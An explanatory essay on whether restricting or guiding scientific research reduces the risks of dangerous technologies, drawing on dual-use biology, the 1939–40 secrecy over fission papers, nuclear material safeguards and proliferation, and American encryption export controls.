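# Can restricting or guiding scientific research reduce the risks of dangerous technologies?

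## The question and the arguments on each side

Dual-use research is scientific work whose results can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. In 2014 a group of microbiologists faced this problem with a new strain of botulinum toxin, the deadliest poison known, for which there was no effective antitoxin. Publishing its sequence would let other laboratories start looking for a remedy, but it would also give anyone who wanted the poison a description of it. The researchers withheld the sequence until scientists found that an existing antitoxin neutralised the new strain, and published it in June 2015 (Evans, Selgelid and Simpson, 2022, *Reconciling Regulation with Scientific Autonomy in Dual-use Research*).

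That case was easy because the wait was short and had a clear end, and one group could make the decision. Most choices are harder. A funding agency has to judge experiments whose uses nobody can foresee, and a government that forbids a line of work may see another country take it up. Scientists and governments have still tried to reduce the dangers by restricting or guiding the research itself. Nuclear physicists argued in 1939 over whether to withhold their papers, and similar disputes continue today over research on viruses and artificial intelligence. People still disagree about whether such efforts reduce the danger or only change who does the work and when.

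Restricting research means forbidding it, pausing it, refusing to fund it or limiting access to it. Guiding research is a milder approach that uses funding, norms and persuasion to change which research people do, or in what order, without forbidding any of it.

### Four means of lowering the danger

Persuasion can stop research before it begins. It may lead one researcher to refuse the work, or it may lead to a moratorium, which is an agreed or imposed pause on a defined kind of research, for a set time or until some condition is met. A voluntary pause needs no inspectors, but it also can't stop a researcher who disagrees.

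Awareness campaigns are less demanding. They use courses, codes of conduct and questions on grant forms to try to make sure that scientists consider how their work could be misused, but leave the choice of project to them. In 2020, for example, the organisers of the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in computer science began requiring authors to describe the wider consequences of their work.

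Safety measures allow research to continue but change its conditions, for example by requiring sealed rooms, weakened organisms or trained staff. Most of these measures belong to biosafety, which aims to prevent accidents with organisms. Biosecurity aims to prevent theft and misuse, against which a sealed room offers only partial protection because people elsewhere can still misuse a published method.

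Access controls are rules that let only approved people obtain or use a material, dataset, tool or facility. They depend on finding a control point, which is a scarce, detectable input needed to make the dangerous technology.

Much of the literature on catastrophic risk treats governance as a decision to allow or forbid research. Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, objects that this leaves out most of what shapes research, including how scientists train, what their colleagues admire, and what their professional bodies expect. The objection matters because some arguments against forbidding research do not apply to guiding it, and several do not apply to safety rules.

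### The case for restriction

The case for restricting research rests on three premises. Some results cannot be taken back once other people know them. Preventing a danger can take far fewer resources than defending against it. And the harm a technology does depends on whether protection arrives before or after it. If all three hold for a line of research, then on this argument scientists should avoid it, or at least delay it until the protection exists.

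The best-known image for the first premise comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Sundaram summarises. Humanity draws inventions like balls from an urn and cannot put them back. Nearly all so far have been white or grey, but the urn may hold a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Anders Sandberg makes the same point in *Differential Technology Development* with the example of nuclear weapons. These happen to need rare substances that only large and costly plants can refine, but before physicists worked out the details, nobody had reason to be sure that household ingredients would not be enough.

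Publishing a result does not by itself give others the ability to use it. Matt Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, cites a 2014 book in which Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that the main obstacle to making bioweapons is the difficulty of doing the biology, rather than of getting the materials. People cannot acquire that skill just by reading a paper, and it can be lost when those who have it are gone. Clancy adds that artificial intelligence may lower this barrier.

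Restricting research is clearly easier than defending against its results in some cases. If a laboratory found an easy way to make a pathogen as contagious, deadly and hard to treat as smallpox, it could withhold one paper, whereas defending against the pathogen would require getting vaccines to the whole world in time. This is not true wherever the defence depends on the research itself, because scientists can't test a vaccine against an organism they aren't allowed to study.

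Speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones, so that protection arrives first, is called differential technology development. Sandberg finds an early example in China's Warring States era, when the followers of Mo Zi spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical. He also imagines two histories in which technologies arrived in a different order. There was no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the epidemics that emptied much of the New World need not have happened. If rockets had come before nuclear weapons, there might have been settlements off the planet to survive a nuclear war. Clancy imagines a present-day philanthropist who funds work to improve scientific institutions, and it succeeds. People become healthier and richer, but one of the discoveries that arrive early lets individuals engineer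 new bioweapons, some years before the defences that would have stopped them.

Differential development does not by itself require a ban. Sandberg thinks speeding up beneficial technologies deserves more attention than slowing dangerous ones, because control has such a mixed record. He suggests that a funder might speed up safety technologies that make a dangerous technology less harmful, defensive technologies that protect against it, and substitutes that make it unnecessary. The premise that the order in which technologies arrive matters therefore supports guiding research at least as strongly as restricting it.

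### If everything gets invented anyway

A common reply is that delay is pointless because what can be invented will be. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a careful version of this claim, called the technological completion conjecture. It holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. On this view, a capability that funders neglect today will come by an indirect route, or general progress will make it easy enough to need only a tiny effort.

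Bostrom does not claim that the conjecture is certain. It would be false if some possible capability stayed out of reach however long people worked on it, or if people never developed one that they could have. Sandberg notes that, strictly speaking, it must be false, since time and resources are finite and there are more possible machines than anyone could build, but he considers this a quibble. He worries that the conjecture may be roughly right, in which case future societies will have very dangerous tools within reach, and he takes that as a reason to try to make it false.

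Even if the conjecture is true, it concerns only what people eventually obtain. Bostrom says that funding can bring some capabilities forward, that the outcome may depend on the order in which they arrive, and that having a capability does not mean using it. The conjecture is compatible with a ten-year delay, but it does not address what happens during those years, which determines whether the delay is worth anything.

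Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, wanted to give up the most dangerous technologies, not just delay them. In *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, published in *Wired* in 2000, he argued that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics differ from nuclear weapons because people could misuse them with knowledge alone, without large facilities or rare materials, and because their products might copy themselves. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant no longer pursuing certain kinds of knowledge. The inventor Ray Kurzweil replied most fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He argued that giving up whole fields would forfeit their benefits, require something like a totalitarian state to enforce it, and drive the work underground to the least scrupulous people. He accepted relinquishing particular dangerous applications, and wanted heavy spending on defences, modelled on the long fight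 against computer viruses.

Bill Joy and Ray Kurzweil agreed more than their exchange suggests. In 2005 they wrote a *New York Times* article together opposing the publication of the full genome of the 1918 influenza virus. They disagreed about how broad a restriction can be before it does more harm than good, and the general case against restriction is also strongest on that question.

### The case against

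Opponents of restricting research argue that it fails to remove the danger and does damage of its own. They say it fails because useful and harmful techniques are too closely related to separate, another laboratory will do the work if one abstains, and nobody can tell in advance which results will prove dangerous. They say it does damage because it gives up the benefits of the forbidden research, gives officials a power they may abuse, and limits science to a licensed few.

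The claim that useful and harmful research cannot be separated comes from the mathematician John von Neumann (1955), in *Can We Survive Technology*, an article for the magazine *Fortune*. He was then a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission and had direct experience of secrecy. He argued that technologies and the sciences under them depend on one another so closely that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would hold back any one of them. Even in the short run, he thought it is never possible "to separate the lions from the lambs", or harmful techniques from useful ones. He estimated that military secrecy works for perhaps five years and that a division of subjects into useful and harmful would probably break down within ten. Whoever broke a ban would also gain an advantage, so it would need worldwide enforcement, and an authority strong enough to provide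 it could exist only if nations had already settled the disputes that make weapons dangerous. His last and, in his view, most important objection was that prohibition ran against the whole spirit of the industrial age. Von Neumann offered no cure and recommended only patience and a long series of small, correct decisions.

Von Neumann granted that a gain of a few years may matter for military secrets, but he objected to bans on technology because the separation of useful from harmful work would have to last. Clancy replies that it may no longer have to, because if artificial intelligence is about to transform what societies can do, including how they defend themselves, several years of differential development could be worth a good deal. On this reading, von Neumann's estimate indicates how much time restriction can provide.

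Von Neumann's claim that harmful technology can't be separated from useful technology is also too general. Sandberg reviewed many attempts to ban or control technologies and found that they tend to work when the necessary equipment is large, expensive and visible, when few people want the technology, or when one body decides and enforces the rules. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in places that are hard to watch, when the incentives are strong, and when many parties have a say. In the 1990s, for example, the American government failed to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad because code is easy to send across borders. None of the bans he reviewed was completely effective. How far people can separate the harmful from the useful therefore depends on the technology, and von Neumann is probably right about methods that fit in a computer file.

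Replaceability is the degree to which someone else will do the work if one researcher, laboratory or country declines. When it is high, abstaining changes little except who does the work, and it can make things worse if the replacement is less careful. A 1996 US law barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, but the work continued with money from private sources and from several states, which wanted to keep it from moving overseas.

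An example shows how replaceability and error combine. Suppose that ten laboratories could each run an experiment that would do more harm than good, and that each has an independent 10% chance of misjudging it and going ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9^10, or about 35%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 65%. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this the unilateralist's curse. When each of several well-meaning agents can act alone and follows only their own judgement, somebody acts more often than is best for all. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, starts with the same effect at auctions, where the winner may well be the bidder who overestimated the value of the goods.

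In this example, a shared norm or rule reduces the risk much more than one laboratory's restraint. If one of the ten laboratories becomes certain to abstain, the risk falls only from 65% to 61%. If a norm shared by all ten halves each one's chance of going ahead, the risk falls to 40%. If a rule lets the experiment proceed only when at least two laboratories independently favour it, the risk falls to 26%. These figures assume that the laboratories err independently. If they read the same warnings and talk to one another, their mistakes overlap, and the risk that at least one errs is smaller.

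Bostrom and his co-authors conclude that agents in this position should give weight to what the group would decide rather than act on their own view alone. They concede that the historical record may not favour such a principle, since much of what people now count as progress began with dissenters whom institutions wanted to stop. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on that concession. It argues that conformity, loyalty and the punishment of dissent already hold people back, so a further rule of deference would mostly slow down useful work, and that in the few areas that call for caution, such as weapons, the harms are widely known anyway. Giving several groups a veto can also block useful research. If any of ten committees can veto a useful experiment and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly doing so, the experiment is blocked 65%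 of the time.

Any policy that singles out particular research depends on predicting where that research will lead, which is difficult. The discovery of insulin began with experiments on the pancreas in 1889 that were part of a study of digestion, and few people in the 1960s guessed that work on certain bacterial enzymes would give biologists their main tool for cutting and joining DNA. Research can also prove unexpectedly dangerous. In 2001, Australian scientists reported that they had unintentionally made a mousepox virus that overcame vaccination. Legislators are even less likely to define correctly what should be restricted. After Dolly the sheep was cloned, they introduced bills against human cloning in at least 26 American states. The bills contained at least 14 definitions of cloning, and some drafts would have covered the birth of identical twins. Funders who want protective technology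 to be developed first avoid the problem of badly drafted laws, but they still have to guess which technologies will protect people.

Scientists most readily object that restrictions would sacrifice the benefits of research, and Clancy's calculation puts the past returns to science so high that only very large dangers outweigh them. Familiar examples such as chemotherapy, which grew out of research on mustard gas, give this objection limited support. The philosopher Heather Douglas told the magazine New Humanist in 2022 that nobody would say medicine needed chemical weapons to develop it. The law on recreational drugs is a better example. Sandberg notes that decades of prohibition left production and use widespread, while scientific study of the drugs shrank drastically. Researchers, unlike criminals, work in the open, need grants and obey the law. A ban on research therefore restricts the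 people most likely to find protection against dangerous technologies.

### The power to forbid

Evans and his co-authors think some censorship of dual-use results is justifiable, because the claim that openness always does more good than harm is not credible when the harm could be a pandemic. They also take the danger of abuse seriously. Governments that silence their opponents also appeal to the dangers of speech, so weighing only harms and benefits can excuse almost anything.

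They add that honest regulators will tend to overrate the harm of research and underrate its benefit, because no one thanks an agency when research it allowed leads to a cure years later, but everyone blames it when the research leads to a disaster. Scientists who cannot predict the agency's decision will then avoid projects that are close to what is prohibited, and this chilling effect will stop research that no one meant to stop. Something similar happened outside biology after the Dickey Amendment, a 1996 rider, barred the American Centers for Disease Control and Prevention from spending its injury-prevention money on promoting gun control. The agency took this as a ban on all research into gun violence, and Congress did not clarify the matter until 2018. Douglas concludes that a ban has to be explicit, precise, known to everyone and open to challenge.

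Evans and colleagues draw their remedies from free speech theory. They argue that a body that rules on research should be independent of the agencies that fund it and of politicians who fear bad press, just as judges who do not depend on elections can strike down laws that silence critics. American courts also demand more of restrictions on what someone says than of restrictions on when or where they say it. Under this strict scrutiny, a restriction must serve a compelling interest, be narrowly tailored to it and use the least restrictive means available. The botulinum decision resembles a restriction on timing, since it ended when an antitoxin appeared, but a permanent ban on describing a method would have to pass strict scrutiny. Evans and colleagues also borrow an example from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, in which a liberal state may ban instructions for home-made bombs if the ban is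 worded too narrowly to be used against radical pamphlets. These requirements concern the form that restrictions take, and a government could meet them.

Worldwide enforcement is harder to justify. Bostrom discusses preventive policing backed by global government as a remedy for "black ball" technologies, but he doubts that it would be desirable on balance. The dangers would have to be both very large and very likely to justify such a measure, which would also concentrate in one place the power that Evans and colleagues warn about.

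Some fear that requiring permits would leave science to a licensed few. Large institutions can pay for guards, paperwork and compliance officers, while a small laboratory, a foreign student or an amateur may give up. With fewer people able to repeat an experiment, errors last longer. But licences can set conditions without limiting research to a fixed group of people. Britain has done this for animal experiments since 1986, requiring separate licences for the scientist, the laboratory and the research programme. The American rules for pathogen laboratories after 2001 provide the most evidence on how many people such a system excludes.

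### From research to use

Many calls to stop research on a technology are based on objections to its deployment. Pamuk (2021) describes the usual argument in *Risk and Fear*: research on a technology will lead to its deployment, there are decisive moral reasons against deployment, and therefore nobody should do the research. Calls to halt work on autonomous weapons and on geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the climate, follow this argument.

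The argument is weakest in its claim that the technology will be deployed. If deployment is only possible, the conclusion requires an estimate of how likely it is and how much less likely it becomes if these particular researchers stop, which depends partly on whether others would replace them. The historical record is mixed. The United States seeded clouds during the Vietnam War, and states agreed in 1977 to ban hostile weather modification, but militarily useful control of the weather still does not exist. In 1995 governments banned lasers designed to blind soldiers before any army had used them in battle, and interest in such weapons has stayed low. Human reproductive cloning did not follow the cloning of Dolly the sheep, though Sandberg attributes this mainly to lack of demand. But George Poste, then head of a bioscience institute at Arizona State University, told the National Academy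 of Sciences in 2003 that no dramatic new technology that could redress military inferiority had ever gone unused.

The argument that research leads to use is stronger for some technologies than for others. To put a fleet of autonomous weapons into service, a state has to decide to do it, pay for it and give orders, and opponents can still stop it at each of those steps. The argument is nearly sound when research produces instructions that one person can follow, because there are no such steps at which opponents could intervene.

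Pamuk accepts that no one can settle such predictions in advance and asks what is permissible in the meantime. Starting from the ethical rules for experiments on human subjects, Pamuk concludes that a society may restrict research to prevent harms that would come only from later use, and that it may do so because of public fear, before there is enough evidence of danger. The first conclusion is hard to reject if any result is ever too dangerous to produce. The second is much more doubtful. Heart transplants and in vitro fertilisation once disturbed many people who later accepted them, and a rule based on public fear would have stopped both.

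### What a case has to show

Judging a past restriction a success requires evidence that it delayed or stopped people who were able and willing to do the work, and that the time gained was useful, whether for developing a defence, negotiating a treaty or finding a safer method. The absence of a disaster is not enough, because the danger may have been imaginary, the technique too difficult or the product unwanted. The assessment must also include the benefits lost through the restriction.

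Evidence against restriction has to meet a similar standard. If one laboratory in ten breaks a pause, the pause may still have been worthwhile because it delayed the other nine. It would be far stronger evidence against restriction if the work moved elsewhere without losing time, if the rule stopped protective research but not dangerous research, or if officials used their power for some other purpose. By this standard, the botulinum decision of 2014 supports neither side strongly. The wait was short and did little harm, but the antitoxin had existed all along, and the danger was smaller than the researchers had reason to think.

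## Nuclear physics: withheld papers and controlled uranium

Nuclear weapons are the longest-running case in which people have tried both persuasion and controlling a material. Physicists first tried persuasion in 1939, when they asked one another to withhold papers on splitting uranium. After the war, governments turned to controlling the uranium itself, and they still control it today.

### Szilard's appeal

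In December 1938 in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron hits it, a process physicists named fission. If the splitting nucleus releases two or more neutrons, these can split further nuclei and start a chain reaction, which might run a power station or cause an explosion.

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled to England to escape Nazi persecution, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) recounts that in 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with one another. The idea of scientific secrecy was alien to leading British physicists. They also thought his chain reaction would not work, and they were right about the mechanisms he then had in mind.

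By January 1939 Szilard was in New York and had approached Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" By Szilard's account, Fermi called a chain reaction a remote possibility and put it at 10%, and their colleague Isidor Rabi replied that 10% was not remote if they might die of it. Both Szilard and Fermi thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely danger and Szilard by preparing for it.

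On 2 February, Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot (later Joliot-Curie), who led the strongest French group. Szilard said that physicists might have to keep such results out of print, and that he would cable if they agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on fission, but didn't mention secrecy. When no cable came, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

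The Columbia physicists had found the same neutrons. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what remained of Czechoslovakia, and then asked the journal to delay printing. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled Halban a proposal. Authors would submit papers as usual, so that the journal could certify who had been first, but it would not print them until it was clear that they would do no harm. Meanwhile, manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr doubted that anyone could keep the secret, but agreed to go along. A group in Washington that had also seen neutrons promised to hold back its future papers.

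The French had several reasons to refuse. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists. He and his colleagues expected a bomb to take many years, if anyone could build one at all. They thought industrial power was much closer, and they needed to publish first to attract money for it. They also doubted that everyone would keep an unprecedented pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They had also seen an American press release about the Washington group's work and concluded that the news was already out. Joliot's team replied that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard cabled back that the Washington paper concerned a harmless side effect, and Joliot answered that he would publish.

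Both laboratories acted on false beliefs about what others knew. The French thought physicists everywhere were racing to measure the neutrons, but Weart found that only the Columbia group was doing a similar experiment. At Columbia, the dean, George Pegram, decided to publish, partly because Rabi had wrongly inferred that the results were common knowledge. Rabi had discovered that a physicist in Illinois knew them, but Szilard himself had told that physicist and sworn him to secrecy. People in this position easily overestimate how replaceable they are, because they know they have rivals but can't see what those rivals are doing.

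On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. George Thomson alerted the British government. The paper that Szilard had tried to stop helped to start official research in at least two countries. But Hahn and Strassmann had already published their discovery, so a successful pact would have delayed such research, perhaps by months, and could not have kept fission from the Germans.

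### The committee of 1940

American journals continued to publish fission research for another year. In February 1940, Szilard withheld a long paper in which he concluded that a reactor would probably work. He also persuaded a graduate student to hold back a thesis, and suggested paying young physicists who withheld papers, because they had no established reputations to rely on. The government's uranium committee let scientists decide whether to publish.

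Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin found a better method. He persuaded the National Research Council, an arm of the National Academy of Sciences, to set up a committee on publications, and took charge of its work on uranium. Weart places this around the beginning of June 1940, while the official American history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes* (1945), dates Breit's proposal to a meeting in April. Breit wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee circulated each paper by post for comment, released the harmless ones and restricted the rest to a few researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of their authors' public spirit.

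Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without any law or government participation. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier, but that the country was now "essentially on a war basis". German troops were then pursuing the defeated French army.

The war was the main reason for the change, but Breit's plan also required less cooperation than Szilard's. It needed the consent of editors in one country, where almost every important physics paper passed through the office of the *Physical Review*. Szilard had needed laboratories in four countries to trust one another. He also had no job or home in 1939, while Breit had the Academy's support.

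### What the silence did abroad

The best-known claim that this secrecy was useful concerns graphite. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a substance that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap, while the main alternative, heavy water, was extremely scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it very small. Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret. Fermi lost his temper but complied after Pegram took Szilard's side.

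Weart suggests that publishing the figure might have changed the course of the war. When Walther Bothe measured the absorption in Heidelberg in January 1941, he got a much higher value, and the German project turned to heavy water, of which it never had enough. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor experiments, also attributes the German decision to Bothe's error.

In *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), Park, Herzele and Koeth returned to the German reports and recalculated the experiments with modern data. Physicists express how strongly carbon absorbs neutrons as an area, here in millibarns, and the modern value for pure carbon is about 3.2. Bothe got 7.5, just under the limit of 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated for a working reactor. Fermi had got 3.0, almost certainly by luck, since a repetition in 1942 gave 4.9.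 Both sides used the same wrong figure for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons. The larger difference was in the graphite. Bothe's sample contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons strongly, while the American graphites, after correction, had between 1.4 and 3.4. Wilhelm Hanle, a German colleague, detected the boron a few months after Bothe's experiment. In its review of February 1942, the German army acknowledged small boron impurities but judged it practically impossible to make purer carbon.

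On this evidence, the withheld figure probably mattered little. Werner Heisenberg had already predicted a value of 3.0 in 1939, the same number Fermi kept secret. If Fermi had published, Bothe might have suspected his sample earlier, but he would still have lacked clean raw material. The Americans succeeded because they found an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and gave its processing the highest war priority. Germany lost its American coke imports in January 1940 and needed the coke it had for steel.

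A second withheld paper contained a more dangerous idea. In May 1940 Louis Turner of Princeton worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element that should itself undergo fission. That element was plutonium, later used in the Nagasaki bomb. Turner agreed to delay his paper, but in June Berkeley physicists who had not seen the connection published a report on the first step in the *Physical Review*. In Germany, Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker proposed a similar route to an explosive that July, and Fritz Houtermans described the plutonium route in a report of August 1941. Withholding Turner's paper therefore gained little more than a year.

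Withholding papers can also reveal a secret. The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing new work on nuclear physics, correctly concluded that there was a secret project, and wrote to Stalin in April 1942 to urge a Soviet one. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist who had worked on the British and American bombs, reviewed David Holloway's history of the Soviet project for The New York Review of Books in 1995 and thought it unclear whether the letter alone would have made any difference. Soviet spies were supplying better evidence. Holloway says in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018) that a British report judging a bomb feasible reached Moscow in October 1941, six months before Flerov wrote. Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trap. Stalin ordered a project only in September 1942, after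 news of German work arrived by another route. According to an archive's summary of a letter to Beria, Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, credited both the scientists and the spies.

Flerov's discovery is better evidence that secrecy has a weakness than that secrecy did damage, because the Soviet project stayed small until Hiroshima. In May 1945 its leaders were asking for only about 400 more people. By 1951 over 600,000 were working on it. Open publication had also helped Soviet physicists. Peierls wondered whether to publish a paper on calculating the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction, but he did. Two Soviet physicists used the paper to calculate a critical mass of 10 kilograms before the German invasion stopped their work.

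### From ore to enriched uranium

The first attempt to control nuclear material began with the ore. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb project, believed that uranium was rare and claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled about 90% of the world's uranium and thorium. In August 1945 the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. Its searchers had found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which Kurchatov said saved a year on the first reactor, and in 1946 they found large deposits in eastern Germany. Holloway told the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History that once a state made uranium a priority, it could find it in many kinds of rock. Controlling the ore may have delayed Stalin by a year or two, but it could not delay him for long.

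Enriched uranium is a much better control point than scientific papers. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is U-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction easily. Most nuclear power stations use fuel with 3% to 5% U-235, and bomb designers prefer about 90%. The two main isotopes behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in mass by little more than 1%, so each separation step enriches the uranium only slightly and a plant has to repeat it many times. The wartime plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee did this by forcing uranium gas through porous barriers, in a building half a mile long. Plants of that kind are hard to hide. The uranium itself is easier to hide, because even when highly enriched it gives off little radiation, which a smuggler can shield. Inspectors therefore depend mainly on finding the plants, the specialised purchases and the microscopic particles that enrichment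 leaves on surfaces.

Bomb makers can use plutonium instead, but they need a reactor and a chemical plant to extract it from spent fuel. States therefore have to guard both materials. Neither has many civilian uses at the purity that weapons makers want, so most countries give up little by controlling them strictly.

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, countries without nuclear weapons declare all their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which checks the declarations. For each facility and period, inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out, and compare the result with what is there. They weigh containers, take samples, attach seals and install cameras. The agency's unit is the "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb might need, allowing for losses in manufacture: 25 kilograms of U-235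 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. In the early 2020s, the agency applied these checks in about 190 countries, at more than 1,300 facilities and other locations, for roughly 150 million euros a year.

An audit works well on objects that inspectors can count, such as fuel rods, but less well on powders and liquids. If a reprocessing plant handles 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Cameras and seals have to make up for this uncertainty. In 1991, inspectors in defeated Iraq exposed a more serious weakness when they found a large enrichment programme that the government had not declared. Since 1997 the agency has offered states an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access and lets them look for undeclared work.

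### Research reactors

Research reactors were the main civilian users of highly enriched uranium, and the United States and the Soviet Union had supplied many of them with the fuel. The reactors used it because a small core of concentrated U-235 produces the intense neutron beams that experiments need. In 1978 the United States began a programme to convert these reactors to fuel enriched to below 20% U-235, the official limit for low-enriched uranium.

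The difficulty was fitting enough U-235 into the same space. A fuel plate at 93% enrichment holds almost five times as much U-235 as a plate at just under 20% with the same total amount of uranium. Engineers therefore developed denser fuels, and by the late 1980s one of them held 4.8 grams of uranium per cubic centimetre, enough for most reactors. By the mid-2020s, more than 100 reactors and isotope plants had converted or closed, according to the American programme, which had also removed or confirmed the disposal of about seven tonnes of weapons-usable material. The large Western producers of molybdenum-99, the source of the most widely used medical isotope, had also stopped irradiating highly enriched uranium.

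This guides research as much as it restricts it, since the scientists kept their reactors and usually lost only a little performance. Some still resisted, and the research reactor in Munich opened in 2004 with highly enriched fuel over American objections. The US National Academies counted 74 civilian research reactors still using such fuel in 2016, many of them in Russia. Civilian stocks are a small part of the total. Independent estimates in the mid-2020s put the world's highly enriched uranium at about 1,240 tonnes, nearly all of it held by states with nuclear weapons.

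### How many countries have the bomb

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them. No terrorist group is known to have obtained enough material for a weapon. The largest seizures of smuggled highly enriched uranium, such as the 2.7 kilograms that Czech police found in Prague in 1994, were about a tenth of what the International Atomic Energy Agency thinks a bomb requires.

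Material control is only part of the reason nuclear weapons have not spread further. West Germany and Japan had the industry to make bombs but relied on American protection instead. American pressure stopped secret programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. But the scarcity of the material made this diplomacy possible, because a government that has to build a large plant first gives its allies years to notice and object. For terrorists, who have no alliances to lose, the lack of material is probably the main obstacle.

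Controls on nuclear technology have also failed seriously. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the 1970s for a Dutch contractor to the European enrichment company Urenco and took centrifuge designs home. Centrifuges are fast-spinning cylinders that separate the isotopes in uranium gas, using much less space than porous barriers and a small fraction of the electricity. Pakistan tested nuclear bombs in 1998. By then Khan was also selling centrifuge technology abroad through a network of firms that made or shipped parts in several countries. His customers included Iran, Libya and North Korea. Western agencies knew about Khan for years while his sales continued. They exposed the network in 2003, when they stopped a ship taking centrifuge parts to Libya.

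Centrifuges made enrichment plants much easier to hide. Iran built one inside a mountain at Fordow and acknowledged it only in 2009, shortly before Western leaders announced that their intelligence agencies had found it. In 2010 North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall that it said held 2,000 centrifuges, inside a complex that satellites had photographed for years.

Inspectors found in 1992 that North Korea's account of its plutonium did not match their samples, but other governments failed to stop the country from building a bomb over the next fourteen years. They negotiated, made threats and obtained a freeze in 1994, but the freeze collapsed. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

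Iran shows how a state can come close to a weapon while inspectors watch. Most of the work of enrichment comes at the start, because a plant has to process so much natural uranium. On the usual assumptions about waste, a plant that has reached 5% has done about 78% of the work needed for 90%. At 20% it has done about 92%, and at 60% about 98%. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran stayed below 4% and kept only a small stock. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and in 2021 Iran began enriching to 60%. When Israel attacked in June 2025, followed by the United States, the agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms at that level, enough for about ten bombs after further enrichment. Until then, inspectors had known the quantity to within a fraction of a kilogram. Iran suspended cooperation after the attacks, and in November 2025 the agency reported that it could no longer account for the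 stock. The bombing damaged the plants, but it also left inspectors without knowledge of the stock, which would fit in a few vehicles and became much harder to control.

### Encryption, where there was nothing to guard

The United States tried to restrict encryption, a dangerous technology that needs no rare material. From 1954 the government classified encryption as a munition, and exporting it without approval was a federal crime. The rule worked while governments did most of the serious work in the field. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a method for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key, and others soon turned the idea into a practical system. British government mathematicians had made the same discoveries a few years earlier and kept them secret, but this barely delayed the public invention.

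In the early 1980s the National Security Agency, the American code-breaking service, also asked academics to submit papers for voluntary review before publication, much as Breit had, and many agreed. But there was no war, an international research community was growing, and limits on American funding for code-breaking research moved some of it to Europe and Asia.

Export rules lasted longer because American companies dominated the software market. In the 1990s most exported products could use encryption keys of only 40 bits, which allow about 1.1 trillion combinations. In 1995 a French student broke such a key in about eight days by trying combinations on spare computers. A 128-bit key has 2^88 times as many combinations, which makes the same search infeasible. Phil Zimmermann had released a free program with strong encryption in 1991, and it spread around the world. Protesters printed algorithms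 in books and on T-shirts. The Clinton administration proposed the Clipper Chip, which had a way in for the police, but gave it up in 1996.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. The State Department told him he would have to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. He sued, and in 1996 a federal district court held that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999 but withdrew its opinion for a rehearing that never took place, so the case is a weaker precedent than people often assume. Another appeals court took a similar view of source code in 2000. By then the government had removed most restrictions on retail and open-source encryption.

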